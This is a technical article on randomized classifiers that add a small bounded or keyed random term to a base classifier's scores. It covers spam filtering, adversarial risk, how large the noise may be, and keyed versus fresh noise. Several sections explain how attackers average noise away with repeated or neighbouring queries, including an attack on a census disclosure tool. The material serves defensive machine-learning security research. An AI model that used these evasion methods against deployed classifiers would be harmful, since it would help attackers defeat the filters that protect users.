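# Randomized classifiers made by adding a small, efficiently computable random term to a base classifier

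## The construction and the terms it needs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers are deterministic, meaning they give the same answer every time they receive the same input. A randomized classifier's answer also depends on chance. One simple way to build one is to leave an existing classifier unchanged and add a small random number to its score before returning the score, or the label based on it, to the user.

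Security researchers began to randomize classifiers to hide the decision rule from people trying to evade it. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed placing a classifier's boundary partly at random to make attackers who tamper with the training data work harder, and noted that this would also raise the classifier's error rate. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) applied the idea to evasion in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, with a numerical example. A spammer gains 5 if an email gets through the filter, which uses one of two boundaries with equal probability. The spammer loses 3 by making a small edit, which gets past only the lenient boundary, or 6 by making a large edit, which gets past both. If the spammer knows that the lenient boundary is in use, the small edit brings a net gain of 2. A spammer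 who knows only the probabilities expects 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 from the small edit and 5 − 6 = −1 from the large one, and therefore sends the email unedited, and the filter catches it.

### Scores, thresholds and margins

Most classifiers compute a score before they give a label. The base classifier f' is the fixed function that maps an input x to its score f'(x). With two classes, a threshold turns the score into a label. SpamAssassin, the open-source spam filter that Biggio and colleagues used in their experiments, adds up the points that several hundred rules assign to an email and compares the total with a default threshold of 5. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) uses the sign of the score as the label, which amounts to a threshold of 0. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, which is how far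 the score must move before the label changes.

With several classes, f' returns one score per class and the highest score decides the label. In a neural network these scores are often logits, the raw outputs that a final step converts into probabilities. The margin is then the gap between the two highest scores. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) uses a signed version, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. It is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero on the boundary. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gives the same expression as a quantity that an attacker typically tries to reduce.

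The running example is a spam filter whose scores range from −1 (surely legitimate) to 1 (surely spam), with the threshold at 0. An email scores 0.30, so the filter labels it spam with a margin of 0.30.

### Adding the random term

The randomized classifier R(f') has the score

R(f')(x; k) = f'(x) + δ · g(x; k), with |g(x; k)| ≤ 1.

The random term g(x; k) is a number between −1 and 1 that a program computes from the input x and some randomness k. This term is scaled by the bound δ, so the new score lies within δ of the old one for every x and k. The program must also be efficient. In theory, this means its running time is polynomial in the input length and the security parameter (which determines the key length). In practice, it means the program needs little computation per query.

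With fresh noise, the randomness k is drawn anew for every query, so a repeated query gets a different answer. With keyed noise, k is a fixed secret key, and a pseudorandom function (an efficient keyed function whose outputs no efficient test can tell from random without the key) computes g from k and the input, so a repeated query gets the same answer.

For the spam filter, let δ = 0.1, let g be uniform on [−1, 1], and draw g afresh for each query. The email with a base score of 0.30 gets a score of 0.30 + 0.1 · g, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40. Its mean is 0.30 and its standard deviation is 0.1/√3, about 0.058. The label is always spam, because even the lowest possible score is above 0. An email with a base score of 0.04 gets scores between −0.06 and 0.14, and it is labeled legitimate whenever g is below −0.4, which happens in 30% of draws.

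Scores near the ends of the scale may need a small correction. For example, a base score of 0.95 can become 1.05, which is not valid for this filter. Cutting the result back to 1 only brings it closer to f'(x), so the bound still holds.

With several classes, g supplies one number per class, and class i gets the score f'ᵢ(x) + δ · gᵢ(x; k). These numbers must differ between classes to affect the label, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps unchanged. The top score can fall by δ while the runner-up rises by δ, so the gap between them can shrink by up to 2δ. Suppose an image classifier gives 0.50 to cat, 0.35 to dog and 0.15 to fox, again with δ = 0.1. An unlucky draw can change the first two scores to 0.41 and 0.44, which changes the label to dog.

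Some common kinds of noise do not fit the generic notation R(f') as they stand. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no δ bounds it unless the designer cuts off its tails. Random Logit Scaling, the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies the logits by a random factor instead of adding a random term. The scaling never changes the top-ranked class, but it changes large logits more than small ones.

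### When the classifier returns only a label

Many services return only a label, not a score. In that case, the program computes the noisy score R(f')(x; k), compares it with the threshold and returns the resulting label. Adding δ · g to the score has the same effect as subtracting it from the threshold, so the construction is equivalent to keeping the score fixed and varying the threshold between −0.1 and 0.1. The idea appeared earlier in digital watermarking. According to Barreno and colleagues, random thresholds in the program that checks an image or recording for a watermark increase the number of probes an attacker needs to remove the watermark.

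Alternatively, the program can compute the ordinary label and sometimes swap it. In the version that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe, it replaces the label with probability ν by another one, chosen uniformly from the remaining classes. The two methods treat the same emails quite differently:

| Base score | Range of R(f') | Chance of "spam", noise before the threshold | Chance of "spam", label flip with ν = 5% |
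|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 70% | 95% |
| −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 30% | 5% |

Noise added before the threshold affects only emails near the boundary, whereas a random flip of the output is as likely to change clear cases as doubtful ones. With a 5% chance of a flip, the accuracy of a filter that is right on 99% of its mail drops to 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 94.1%. A flip is also not an instance of R(f') with a small δ, because δ would have to be almost 1 to make an email with a score of 0.99 come out as legitimate.

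A program can also sample the label from the class probabilities. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) defines a randomized classifier as one that assigns each input a probability distribution over labels and returns one sample from it per query. All these schemes fit that definition if they draw fresh noise for each query. A deterministic classifier is the special case that puts all the probability on one label.

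### Noise on the output, the input or the weights

R(f') adds its noise to the output. Dashtbani and colleagues sort randomized defences by whether the noise enters at the input, the parameters, the features in a network's intermediate layers, or the output. Only output noise lets the designer fix δ directly.

With noise on the input, the program draws a random η and computes f'(x + η). Pinot and colleagues build their classifiers this way, with Gaussian η. How far the score moves depends on how steeply f' changes around x, so the same amount of noise may barely change one image's score but change another's enough to switch its class. If the base classifier is linear, with f'(x) = w · x + b, then f'(x + η) = f'(x) + w · η, so input noise is equivalent to output noise whose size depends on the weights w but not on x.

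Rota Bulò and colleagues add noise to the weights of a linear function by drawing them from a probability distribution. The score then shifts by the change in the weights times the input's features, so the size of the noise in the score again varies from input to input.

Biggio and colleagues also randomized weights. They computed 100 sets of weights for SpamAssassin's 619 rules and had the filter use one set, chosen with equal probability. When the spammers did not edit their emails, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. When they knew the weights in use and edited their emails optimally, it missed 19.55%. When they knew all 100 sets but not which one was in use, it missed 11.21%. The rate of false alarms stayed at 0.69% throughout. Concealing which set was in use therefore removed a bit less than half of the increase in missed spam. However, the spammers were simulated and could lower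 any rule's score, subject to a penalty, whether or not a real edit would have that effect. This assumption favours the attacker.

### Adversarial examples and kinds of attacker

An adversarial example is an input x of true class y to which an attacker has added a small change τ so that the classifier gives it a label other than y. The change must be no larger than some limit ε, and the changed input must still belong to class y. (Many papers write δ for the attacker's change, but here δ is the bound on the random term.) *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Marson and colleagues, 2020) lists the three usual ways to measure a change to an image: the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance, and the largest alteration to any single pixel. For an email, a natural measure is the number of words added or removed.

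Definitions differ slightly on what counts as a wrong label. Dashtbani and colleagues compare the label of the changed input with the label the classifier gave before the change, while Sharad and colleagues compare it with the true class. The two definitions agree whenever the classifier labeled the original input correctly. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do, a distinction that matters only when there are more than two classes.

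Attackers also differ in what they know. A query attacker can submit inputs and see the classifier's outputs, but does not know its parameters. Score-based attacks track how the scores change with the input. Decision-based attacks use only the label, so a query provides no information until the input crosses a decision boundary. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, the best score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands.

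A white-box attacker knows the parameters of f', the bound δ and the distribution of the noise. With fresh noise, the attacker can know nothing more in advance, because the noise is not drawn until the query arrives. With keyed noise, this definition does not settle whether the attacker also has the key. An attacker with the key can compute every answer in advance and so faces an ordinary deterministic classifier, while one without it still has to guess g.

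Sharad and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who has partial knowledge, for example of the original classifier but not of the defence added to it. For R(f'), this would be someone who has a copy of f' and does not suspect that noise is added. A defence that works only against such an attacker depends on its existence staying secret.

### Risk and adversarial risk

Against a deterministic classifier an adversarial example either works or fails. Against a randomized one it works with some probability, and the definition of error has to take this into account. Pinot and colleagues define the loss on an input x with true label y as the probability, over the draw, that the classifier returns some other label. The risk is the average of this loss over the inputs that the classifier receives:

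risk = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ Pₖ( label of R(f')(x; k) ≠ y ) ].

For the adversarial risk, the attacker first picks the worst change within the limit, and the draw comes afterwards:

adversarial risk = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖τ‖ ≤ ε of Pₖ( label of R(f')(x + τ; k) ≠ y ) ].

Suppose that the email with a score of 0.30 really is spam, and that the spammer's edits can lower its base score by at most 0.26, to 0.04. The base filter still catches it every time, but R(f') misses it in 30% of draws, so the noise makes things worse here. If the spammer can instead lower the score by 0.34, to −0.04, the base filter misses the email every time and R(f') misses it in 70% of draws. With the noise, the chance of a miss rises gradually as the score falls, rather than jumping from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Whether that lowers the adversarial risk over a stream of mail depends on the classifier and on the attacker.

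*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that drawing classifiers at random from a family gives the same lowest achievable ordinary risk as using a single classifier from it, so there is no reason to randomize for accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write the adversarial risk with the maximum inside the average over the draw, which describes an attacker who picks the change after seeing the noise. This risk is never lower than the risk from an attacker who must choose before the draw. Suppose two edits would each bring the email to 0.04, and the random terms for the two edited versions are independent. An attacker who must choose beforehand succeeds with probability 0.30. An attacker who sees both random terms first succeeds if either is low enough, which has probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. With fresh noise, nobody can see the draw in advance,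 so the version by Pinot and colleagues, which puts the average inside the maximum, is correct. The version by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues fits keyed noise when the attacker has the key.

Both versions count a single attempt. The security game that Sharad and colleagues use to formalize attacks on randomized classifiers also lets the attacker enter only one altered version of each starting input. Real spammers can try repeatedly. If the classifier draws new noise for each email and an email has a 30% chance of getting through, then the probability that at least one of ten identical copies gets through is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

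### One draw or a majority vote

R(f') classifies an input using one random draw. It is easy to confuse with randomized smoothing, a better-known technique that also uses noise but combines many draws. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines the smoothed classifier as the one that returns the class the base classifier is most likely to give to x + η, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. In the terms of Pinot and colleagues, smoothing returns the most probable label of a randomized classifier, while a single draw returns a label sampled from that classifier's distribution.

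The smoothed classifier is therefore a fixed function of x. Randomness returns only because nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues' program runs many noisy copies of the input through the base classifier and returns the most frequent label, or abstains if that label's lead over the runner-up is not statistically significant. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The program abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000.

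What the extra work buys is a guarantee. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, then no change to the input of Euclidean length below

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2 the radius comes to about 0.42. Proving such a radius for one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still starts from the same definition. A single draw comes with no certificate of this kind, and costs one evaluation of f'.

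Voting can also make a randomized classifier deterministic. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) writes a randomized classifier as h(x, R), where the second input R is the randomness. It draws t values, R₁ to Rₜ, once in advance and then always returns the majority label over them, because in critical decisions the same case should always get the same label.

Taking a majority vote over draws of R(f'), however, undoes the randomization. The email with a base score of 0.04 is labelled spam in 70% of draws, so a majority over many independent draws will almost certainly be spam, which is the label f' gives it. With two classes and noise that is symmetric around zero, voting over output noise recovers the base classifier's label. Smoothing avoids this because it adds noise to the input, so the vote includes the base classifier's labels for points near x. But for a two-class linear classifier,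 input noise acts as output noise, and Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged.

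## Choosing how large the random term may be

A larger δ makes the classifier's answers less useful to an attacker, but it also gives honest users more wrong labels. The number of additional wrong labels depends mainly on the margins of those users' inputs.

### Labels change only near the boundary

With two classes and a threshold of 0, the random term moves the score by at most δ. If f'(x) > δ, then

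R(f')(x; k) ≥ f'(x) − δ > 0

for every k, so the label stays positive. In the same way, a score below −δ stays negative. The label can therefore change only where |f'(x)| ≤ δ.

With several classes, let t be the class with the highest score and let mⱼ = f'ₜ(x) − f'ⱼ(x) be its lead over another class j. The noise changes this lead to mⱼ + δ(gₜ − gⱼ), which is at least mⱼ − 2δ. The margin m is the smallest lead, so the label can change only where m ≤ 2δ.

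In the running example, with δ = 0.1 and g uniform on [−1, 1], only emails that score between −0.1 and 0.1 are at risk. Within that band, an email changes its label with probability

½ · (1 − |f'(x)|/δ).

An email scoring 0.05 is classified as legitimate when g falls below −0.5, which happens 25% of the time, and as spam otherwise. The probability that the label changes is 50% at the threshold and falls to 0 at the edge of the band.

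If the emails in the band are evenly spread, the average probability that the noise changes a label is one quarter. If 400 of every 10,000 emails fall in the band, about 100 of them, or 1% of all mail, get a different label. Some of these changes correct errors, because a filter makes many of its mistakes near the boundary. If the base filter is right on 60% of the emails in the band, the noise makes about 60 correct labels wrong and about 40 wrong labels correct. The net effect is about 20 more errors per 10,000 emails.

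With several classes and independent uniform terms, a class that trails the top class by m ≤ 2δ overtakes it with probability (2δ − m)²/(8δ²). For the image with scores of 0.50 for cat and 0.35 for dog, setting δ = 0.1 gives dog a probability of 0.05²/0.08, or about 3%, of overtaking cat. Fox can never overtake cat because it trails by 0.35, which is more than 2δ.

### Gaussian noise

Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, it can in principle change any label, and the designer can only control how often. Suppose the program adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each class's score. The difference between two of these noise terms has variance 2σ² and therefore standard deviation √2·σ. A given rival that trails by m overtakes the top class with probability

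Φ(−m/(√2·σ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For m = 0.2 and σ = 0.05, the ratio is 0.2/0.0707 = 2.83, and Φ(−2.83) is about 0.23%. With a single score and a fixed threshold there is only one noise term, so the √2 disappears and the probability is Φ(−|f'(x)|/σ).

To find the σ that gives a chosen error rate K (below one half), invert the formula:

σ = m / (√2 · Φ⁻¹(1 − K)).

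For m = 0.2, an error rate of 1% allows σ = 0.061, and 0.1% allows σ = 0.046.

This formula appears with a mistake in the literature. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, add Gaussian noise to a network's output probabilities and divide the margin by the sum of the two variances. They need the square root of that sum. For zero-mean noise with variances σₜ² and σⱼ², the correct form is

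Φ(−m/√(σₜ² + σⱼ²)).

Rescaling the scores shows that the formula is wrong. If every score is multiplied by ten, the margin grows tenfold but the variances grow a hundredfold, so the formula gives a different error rate for the same classifier. For m = 0.2 and K = 1%, their inverted formula allows σ = 0.21, but the true error rate at that σ is about 25%. The follow-up paper, *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021), repeats the mistake. *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) has the correct form for a unanimous vote of k models, where the lead is k votes.

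The measured accuracies do not depend on the formula. Khan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy at σ = 0.01, which fits the correct version of the formula. With that σ, even a class that scores only 0.05 below the top class ends up above it in about 0.02% of draws.

So far the formula covers one rival. To cover all of them, add up their probabilities:

P(label changes) ≤ Σⱼ Φ(−mⱼ/(√2·σ)).

This is a union bound, so it never understates the risk, but it can overstate it because one draw may lift several rivals above the top class at once. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) proves the bound for a system that adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts of many separately trained models, so that the winning label reveals little about any one training record.

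With nine rivals that all trail by 0.2 and σ = 0.05, the bound is 2.1%. With 999 such rivals it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. To guarantee a total of 1% with 999 rivals, the designer must allow each only about 0.001%, which lowers σ from 0.061 to 0.033. The reduction is modest because the largest of K Gaussian draws grows only in proportion to σ√(ln K), a rate that Park and colleagues derive in their appendix. On most inputs only a few rivals are close, and distant ones add very little to the bound. At σ = 0.05, a rival that trails by 0.5 adds less than one in a trillion.

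The shape of the noise matters as well as its standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 0.05, a rival trailing by 0.2 never overtakes under uniform noise, overtakes in 0.23% of draws under Gaussian noise, and in 0.67% under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. Papernot and colleagues switched from Laplace to Gaussian noise for this reason. (Their text puts the Gaussian figure for a lead of 4σ near 10⁻⁷, but their own bound gives 0.23%.)

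Truncating Gaussian noise makes it a valid case of R(f'). The program discards any draw outside [−δ, δ] and draws again, and g is the accepted draw divided by δ. With σ = 0.05 and a cut at two standard deviations, δ is 0.1 and the program discards about 4.6% of draws. The noise then cannot change the label of any input with a margin above 0.2. If the program instead moved extreme draws back to ±δ, about 4.6% of the noise terms would equal exactly −δ or δ, and someone who sees the scores might notice the pattern.

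### Why one bound fits badly

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured margins, the gaps between the two highest logits, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, three collections of small photographs with 10, 100 and 200 classes. A gap of 1 means the network gives the top class e ≈ 2.7 times the probability of the runner-up. The last column, calculated from the 10th-percentile margin, gives the δ at which a tenth of the images could change label.

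| Dataset and network | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Share of margins below 1 | δ that puts 10% of images at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 2.4% | 1.95 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 13.4% | 0.35 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 9.4% | 0.55 |

On CIFAR-100, any single δ is too small for most images or far too large for the rest, because the margin at the 90th percentile is more than twenty times the margin at the 10th. With δ = 0.35, the noise can reduce the median image's margin of 5.5 by at most 0.7. δ would have to reach 2.75 before the noise could change that image's label. Under uniform noise of that size, an image at the 10th percentile would lose its label to the runner-up class alone in 38% of draws.

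A δ that suits one network may also be wrong for another. Margins are larger on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, even though Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes. Ullah and Khojasteh attribute this to the stronger network used for Tiny-ImageNet, which was pretrained on the full ImageNet.

The right size for the random term also depends on the scale of the scores. The median top probability is 0.994 on CIFAR-100 and above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10. Adding noise of size 0.01 to the probabilities changes almost no labels, but it swamps the information about the other classes, which share less than a millionth of the probability on the median CIFAR-10 image. A designer might want to add noise to the logits instead, where δ has a quite different meaning.

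### A separate bound for each input

The designer can let the bound depend on the margin. Choose a small reserve c > 0 and use

δ(x) = min(δ, (m(x) − c)/2),

or zero if m(x) is below c. Since the noise shrinks any lead by at most 2δ(x), every lead stays at least c when the margin was at least c to begin with. When the margin was smaller, the program adds no noise and the leads stay as they were. Either way the top label never changes. With two classes, the corresponding bound is min(δ, |f'(x)| − c), again with zero as the minimum.

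With c = 0.01, the bound for the email scoring 0.05 shrinks from 0.1 to 0.04. Its score now varies between 0.01 and 0.09, so it is always labeled spam. The bound for the email scoring 0.30 stays at 0.1.

This rule prepares for the worst draw, although the program knows the actual draw before it answers. It can therefore compute the largest safe scale for that draw:

s = min( δ, minⱼ (mⱼ − c)/(gⱼ − gₜ) ),

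where the inner minimum runs over the rivals with gⱼ > gₜ, and s is zero if the result is negative. Rivals that the draw pushes down relative to the top class impose no limit. Take the unlucky draw that lifted dog above cat, with g = −0.9 for cat and 0.9 for dog. With c = 0.01, the scale becomes 0.14/1.8 = 0.078, and the scores come out as 0.43 for cat and 0.42 for dog. A draw that favours cat keeps the full δ = 0.1.

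Ullah and Khojasteh derived this formula for a non-random perturbation designed to hinder copying, and proved that no larger scale keeps the reserve. The proof also holds for any g. With c = 0.05, accuracy stayed the same to within rounding error in all 360 configurations they ran. At one moderate setting, the average image still kept 88% of the requested perturbation strength on CIFAR-100 and about 95% on CIFAR-10 after the limit was applied.

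Noise that preserves labels is an older idea. *MemGuard* (2019) adds noise to a classifier's output probabilities to hide which records were in its training data. The noise must never change the top label, the noisy scores must still form a probability distribution, and the expected sum of the absolute changes must stay within a budget. According to the paper, changing even 1% of labels may be intolerable in finance or healthcare.

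The guarantee reduces security. An attacker who sees only labels gets exactly the labels of f', so the noise gives no protection against decision-based attacks, and any adversarial example that fools f' also fools the randomized classifier. The noise is also weakest near the boundary, where attackers do much of their searching for adversarial examples. Ullah and Khojasteh point out that an attacker who knows the rule also knows that every label is genuine and that the scores of inputs with the smallest margins are unaltered.

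A small relaxation gives every input at least a minimum amount of perturbation, even if its label flips. In tests, this left almost no outputs unaltered and reduced accuracy by 0.30 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10. The loss was small partly because the network had already misclassified many of the images whose labels flipped. The true class was the runner-up for 68% of these misclassified images on CIFAR-10 but only 33% on CIFAR-100, so a flip is less likely to correct an error when there are more classes.

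*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) uses the opposite rule, adding noise only when the highest class probability is below a cutoff, because query attackers have to pass through this region. On ImageNet, with a cutoff of 0.3 and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, this lowered accuracy by about 1% (0.5% to 1.5%, depending on the network). Adding noise to every input lowered accuracy by up to 5%.

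The difference comes from images the network classifies with moderate confidence. The largest of 999 independent noise terms with σ = 0.1 is typically about 0.32. If the top class has probability 0.4 and all the rivals are near 0, a rival overtakes it in roughly a quarter of draws. Below the cutoff, the predicted class changes even more often, but few ordinary images fall there, and the network is often wrong about them anyway.

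The choice between the two rules depends on which output needs protection. A label-preserving bound lets a service obscure its exact scores without ever changing an answer. If the goal is to disrupt a search for the boundary, noise near the boundary is suitable, provided some wrong labels are acceptable.

### A procedure for setting δ

1. **Measure the margins.** Run f' on labelled data that resembles real traffic and that nobody used for training, since margins on training data tend to be larger. Record each margin on the scale where the noise will enter. If the service later divides its logits by 2, every margin halves and δ must halve too.

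2. **Fix a tolerated flip rate.** The two directions may need separate limits. In the running example, a legitimate email scoring −0.05 lands in the spam folder 25% of the time, which may bother users more than a missed piece of spam.

3. **Set δ.** For each recorded margin, compute the probability of a flip from the formulas above, and average over the data. Choose the largest δ that keeps the average within the limit. For the filter with 400 of 10,000 emails in the band, δ = 0.1 gives a flip rate of 1%. Halving δ also halves the number of emails in the band, so δ = 0.05 gives 0.5%. Ullah and Khojasteh tested this kind of forecast by counting the correctly classified images whose margin their perturbation would overcome. At one strength on CIFAR-100 they predicted a loss of 34.9 percentage points and measured 33.3.

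4. **Check accuracy by class.** Accuracy depends on the draw as well as on the data, as Sharad and colleagues note, so a test should include many draws per input. An acceptable average can hide a class with many thin margins. Tran and colleagues studied noisy votes that supplied the training labels for a second model. They found that flips were most likely near the decision boundary and that the resulting loss fell unevenly on different groups of people.

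5. **Check calibration by class.** A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.8 really belong to that class. Noise can spoil this even when it never changes a label. Cutting scores off at the end of the scale also introduces a bias: with δ = 0.1 and uniform noise, a base probability of 0.95 comes out at 0.944 on average. Users who read only the label will not notice, but a bank that multiplies the probability of default by the size of a loan will.

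## Fresh noise, fixed seeds and secret keys

Once δ is set, the program can draw a new random term g for every query, compute g from the input by a public rule, or compute g from the input and a secret key. The choice matters most when an attacker sends the same or nearly the same input many times.

### Averaging out fresh noise

An attacker can average out fresh noise with mean zero by repeating a query. If the attacker sends the same input N times, the N random terms are independent, each with variance σ². Their average has standard deviation σ/√N, so averaging 100 responses reduces the noise tenfold.

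An attacker usually wants to know which of two inputs has the lower base score, for instance an email before and after an edit. Suppose the two base scores differ by Δ and the attacker sends each email N times. The difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/N. If Δ is two standard deviations of that difference, the attacker ranks the emails correctly about 97.7% of the time. Setting Δ = 2√(2σ²/N) and solving for N gives

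N = 8σ²/Δ².

In the running example, σ² = δ²/3, or about 0.0033. Detecting that an edit lowers the score by 0.02 takes about 67 queries to each version, and detecting a drop of 0.002 takes about 6,700. Doubling δ quadruples both query counts.

If the noise is uniform, the attacker can do better than averaging N answers by taking the midpoint between the lowest and the highest, because uniform noise has sharp edges. The midpoint's standard deviation is about √2·δ/N, so it shrinks as 1/N rather than 1/√N. At two standard deviations, the attacker needs about 4δ/Δ queries per email, which is 20 for Δ = 0.02 and 200 for Δ = 0.002. Truncated Gaussian noise also has edges, but fewer draws land near them, so taking the midpoint helps less.

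Fresh noise even lets an attacker who sees only labels estimate scores. The filter labels an email inside the band around the threshold as spam with probability ½ · (1 + f'(x)/δ), and the attacker can estimate that probability by submitting copies and counting the spam labels. With δ = 0.1, a thousand copies of an email with a base score of 0.04 produce about 700 spam labels, give or take 14, so the attacker can estimate the base score as 0.04 ± 0.003. Without noise, the filter would label every copy spam, and the attacker would learn only that the score is above 0.

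Published tests disagree on how practical averaging is. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) calls it impractical because a query attacker would need a huge number of repeats for each estimate of the score's slope. Park and colleagues found that a white-box attacker overcame output noise by averaging between 10 and 100 samples. The size of Δ probably explains much of the difference. A query attacker has to measure slopes from tiny differences between neighbouring scores, whereas a white-box attacker can compute them from the parameters.

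### Keyed noise, step by step

Keyed noise prevents an attacker from averaging out the noise by repeating an input, because the same input always gets the same noise. A pseudorandom function computes bits from a secret key and the input, and these bits look random to anyone without the key, even someone who chooses the inputs. A common choice is HMAC-SHA256, which is built on the SHA-256 hash function. Showing that a classifier stays as secure when such a function replaces true randomness requires a separate proof.

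1. Once, at set-up, draw a key k of 256 random bits from the operating system's secure generator.
2. For each query, put the input in a standard form, so that any two inputs that f' treats alike become identical. The simplest standard form is the exact array of numbers that f' receives after decoding and resizing.
3. Apply the pseudorandom function to the standard form under the key k. With several classes, append the class number and repeat, which gives each class its own random term.
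4. Read the first 64 bits of the output as a whole number U and set g = 2U/2⁶⁴ − 1, which lies between −1 and 1.
5. Return f'(x) + δ · g.

Suppose U/2⁶⁴ is 0.85 for the email with a base score of 0.30. Then g = 0.70, and the score is 0.37 every time this email is queried. The attacker learns from the first answer that the base score lies between 0.27 and 0.47, and repeating the query reveals nothing more. A white-box attacker without the key can subtract f'(x) from the score to learn g for this email, but this doesn't help predict g for any other email.

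LinkedIn has used nearly the same procedure for the statistics it shows advertisers. *PriPeARL* (2018) describes the system, which feeds a fixed secret and the details of the query into a function that returns a fraction between 0 and 1, then converts the fraction into noise with the inverse of the Laplace distribution function. Using the Gaussian distribution function instead would give the Gaussian noise in step 4. Without the secret, an advertiser who knew the algorithm could compute the noise and subtract it.

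All users should share one key. If each account had its own key, a hundred colluding accounts could average their answers and shrink the noise tenfold. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) gives this as a reason for generating noise the same way for every analyst.

The averaging attack works again if inputs that f' treats as identical are not put into the same standard form before the pseudorandom function is applied. Suppose the program feeds the raw text of an email to the pseudorandom function, while f' ignores blank lines. A spammer can then add one blank line, two blank lines and so on. Every version has the same base score but a new random term, so the spammer can average the scores exactly as with fresh noise.

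### Averaging over neighbouring inputs

Even with a perfect standard form, an attacker who never sends the same input twice cannot tell keyed noise from fresh noise, and can average it away in the same manner. The attacker sends N slightly different versions x + ηᵢ and computes

(1/N) Σ f'(x + ηᵢ) + (δ/N) Σ g(x + ηᵢ; k).

The noise in the second term shrinks as 1/√N. The first term differs from f'(x) only by how much f' changes over such small steps. If the attacker uses steps in opposite pairs, η and −η, the linear part of that difference cancels.

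A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Raising or lowering any one of them by one brightness level gives about 300,000 neighbours that a person can't tell apart from the original, far more than the 6,700 needed for Δ = 0.002.

This kind of attack has worked against an algorithm used to protect census data. The Australian Bureau of Statistics runs an online tool, TableBuilder, that adds a random whole number between −r and r to every count, and repeats the same number whenever the same people make up the count. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, got around the repetition by constructing different queries with the same true answer. They ran the tool's algorithm on synthetic data with r = 2, and recovered the counts for a column with more than 107 distinct values using 400 queries per value. When r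 was secret and equal to 5, 200 queries revealed it with a probability above 95%. They favour adding more noise as the number of queries grows. This is of limited use for R(f'), because increasing δ changes more labels.

A coarser standard form gives groups of neighbouring inputs the same noise. If the program rounds brightness in blocks of 16 levels before it applies the pseudorandom function, most one-level changes have no effect on g. But the photograph has so many dimensions that some value is always close to the edge of its block. One value in eight sits at an edge, so a one-level change to any of about 18,800 of the photograph's 150,528 numbers can still produce a new random term.

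An advertiser using LinkedIn's system could try to average away the noise by splitting a period in two at many different points, adding the two noisy counts each time and averaging the sums. *PriPeARL* limits this by building every period from a fixed set of three-hour blocks, days, months and quarters, each with its own noise, so the advertiser has few distinct sums to average. The method relies on time having natural blocks, which photographs and emails lack.

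### Smooth keyed functions

Another remedy is to make g change slowly, so that neighbours have nearly the same noise. A simple example is

g(x; k) = cos(w · x + b),

where the program derives the vector w and the number b from the key. If w has length 1/ℓ, moving the input by a distance h changes g by at most h/ℓ. Averaging over inputs much closer together than ℓ then returns f'(x) + δ · g(x; k), with the noise still in place.

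The drawback is that the difference between two neighbouring noisy scores is almost the same as the difference between their base scores. Suppose a spammer's edit moves the email by ℓ/10. The noise can then change the difference between the two scores by at most δ/10, or 0.01 in the running example. An edit of this size that lowers the base score by 0.02 therefore always lowers the noisy score too, and the spammer can detect this with two queries. With fresh noise, the same comparison took about 134 queries because the spammer had to average out the noise.

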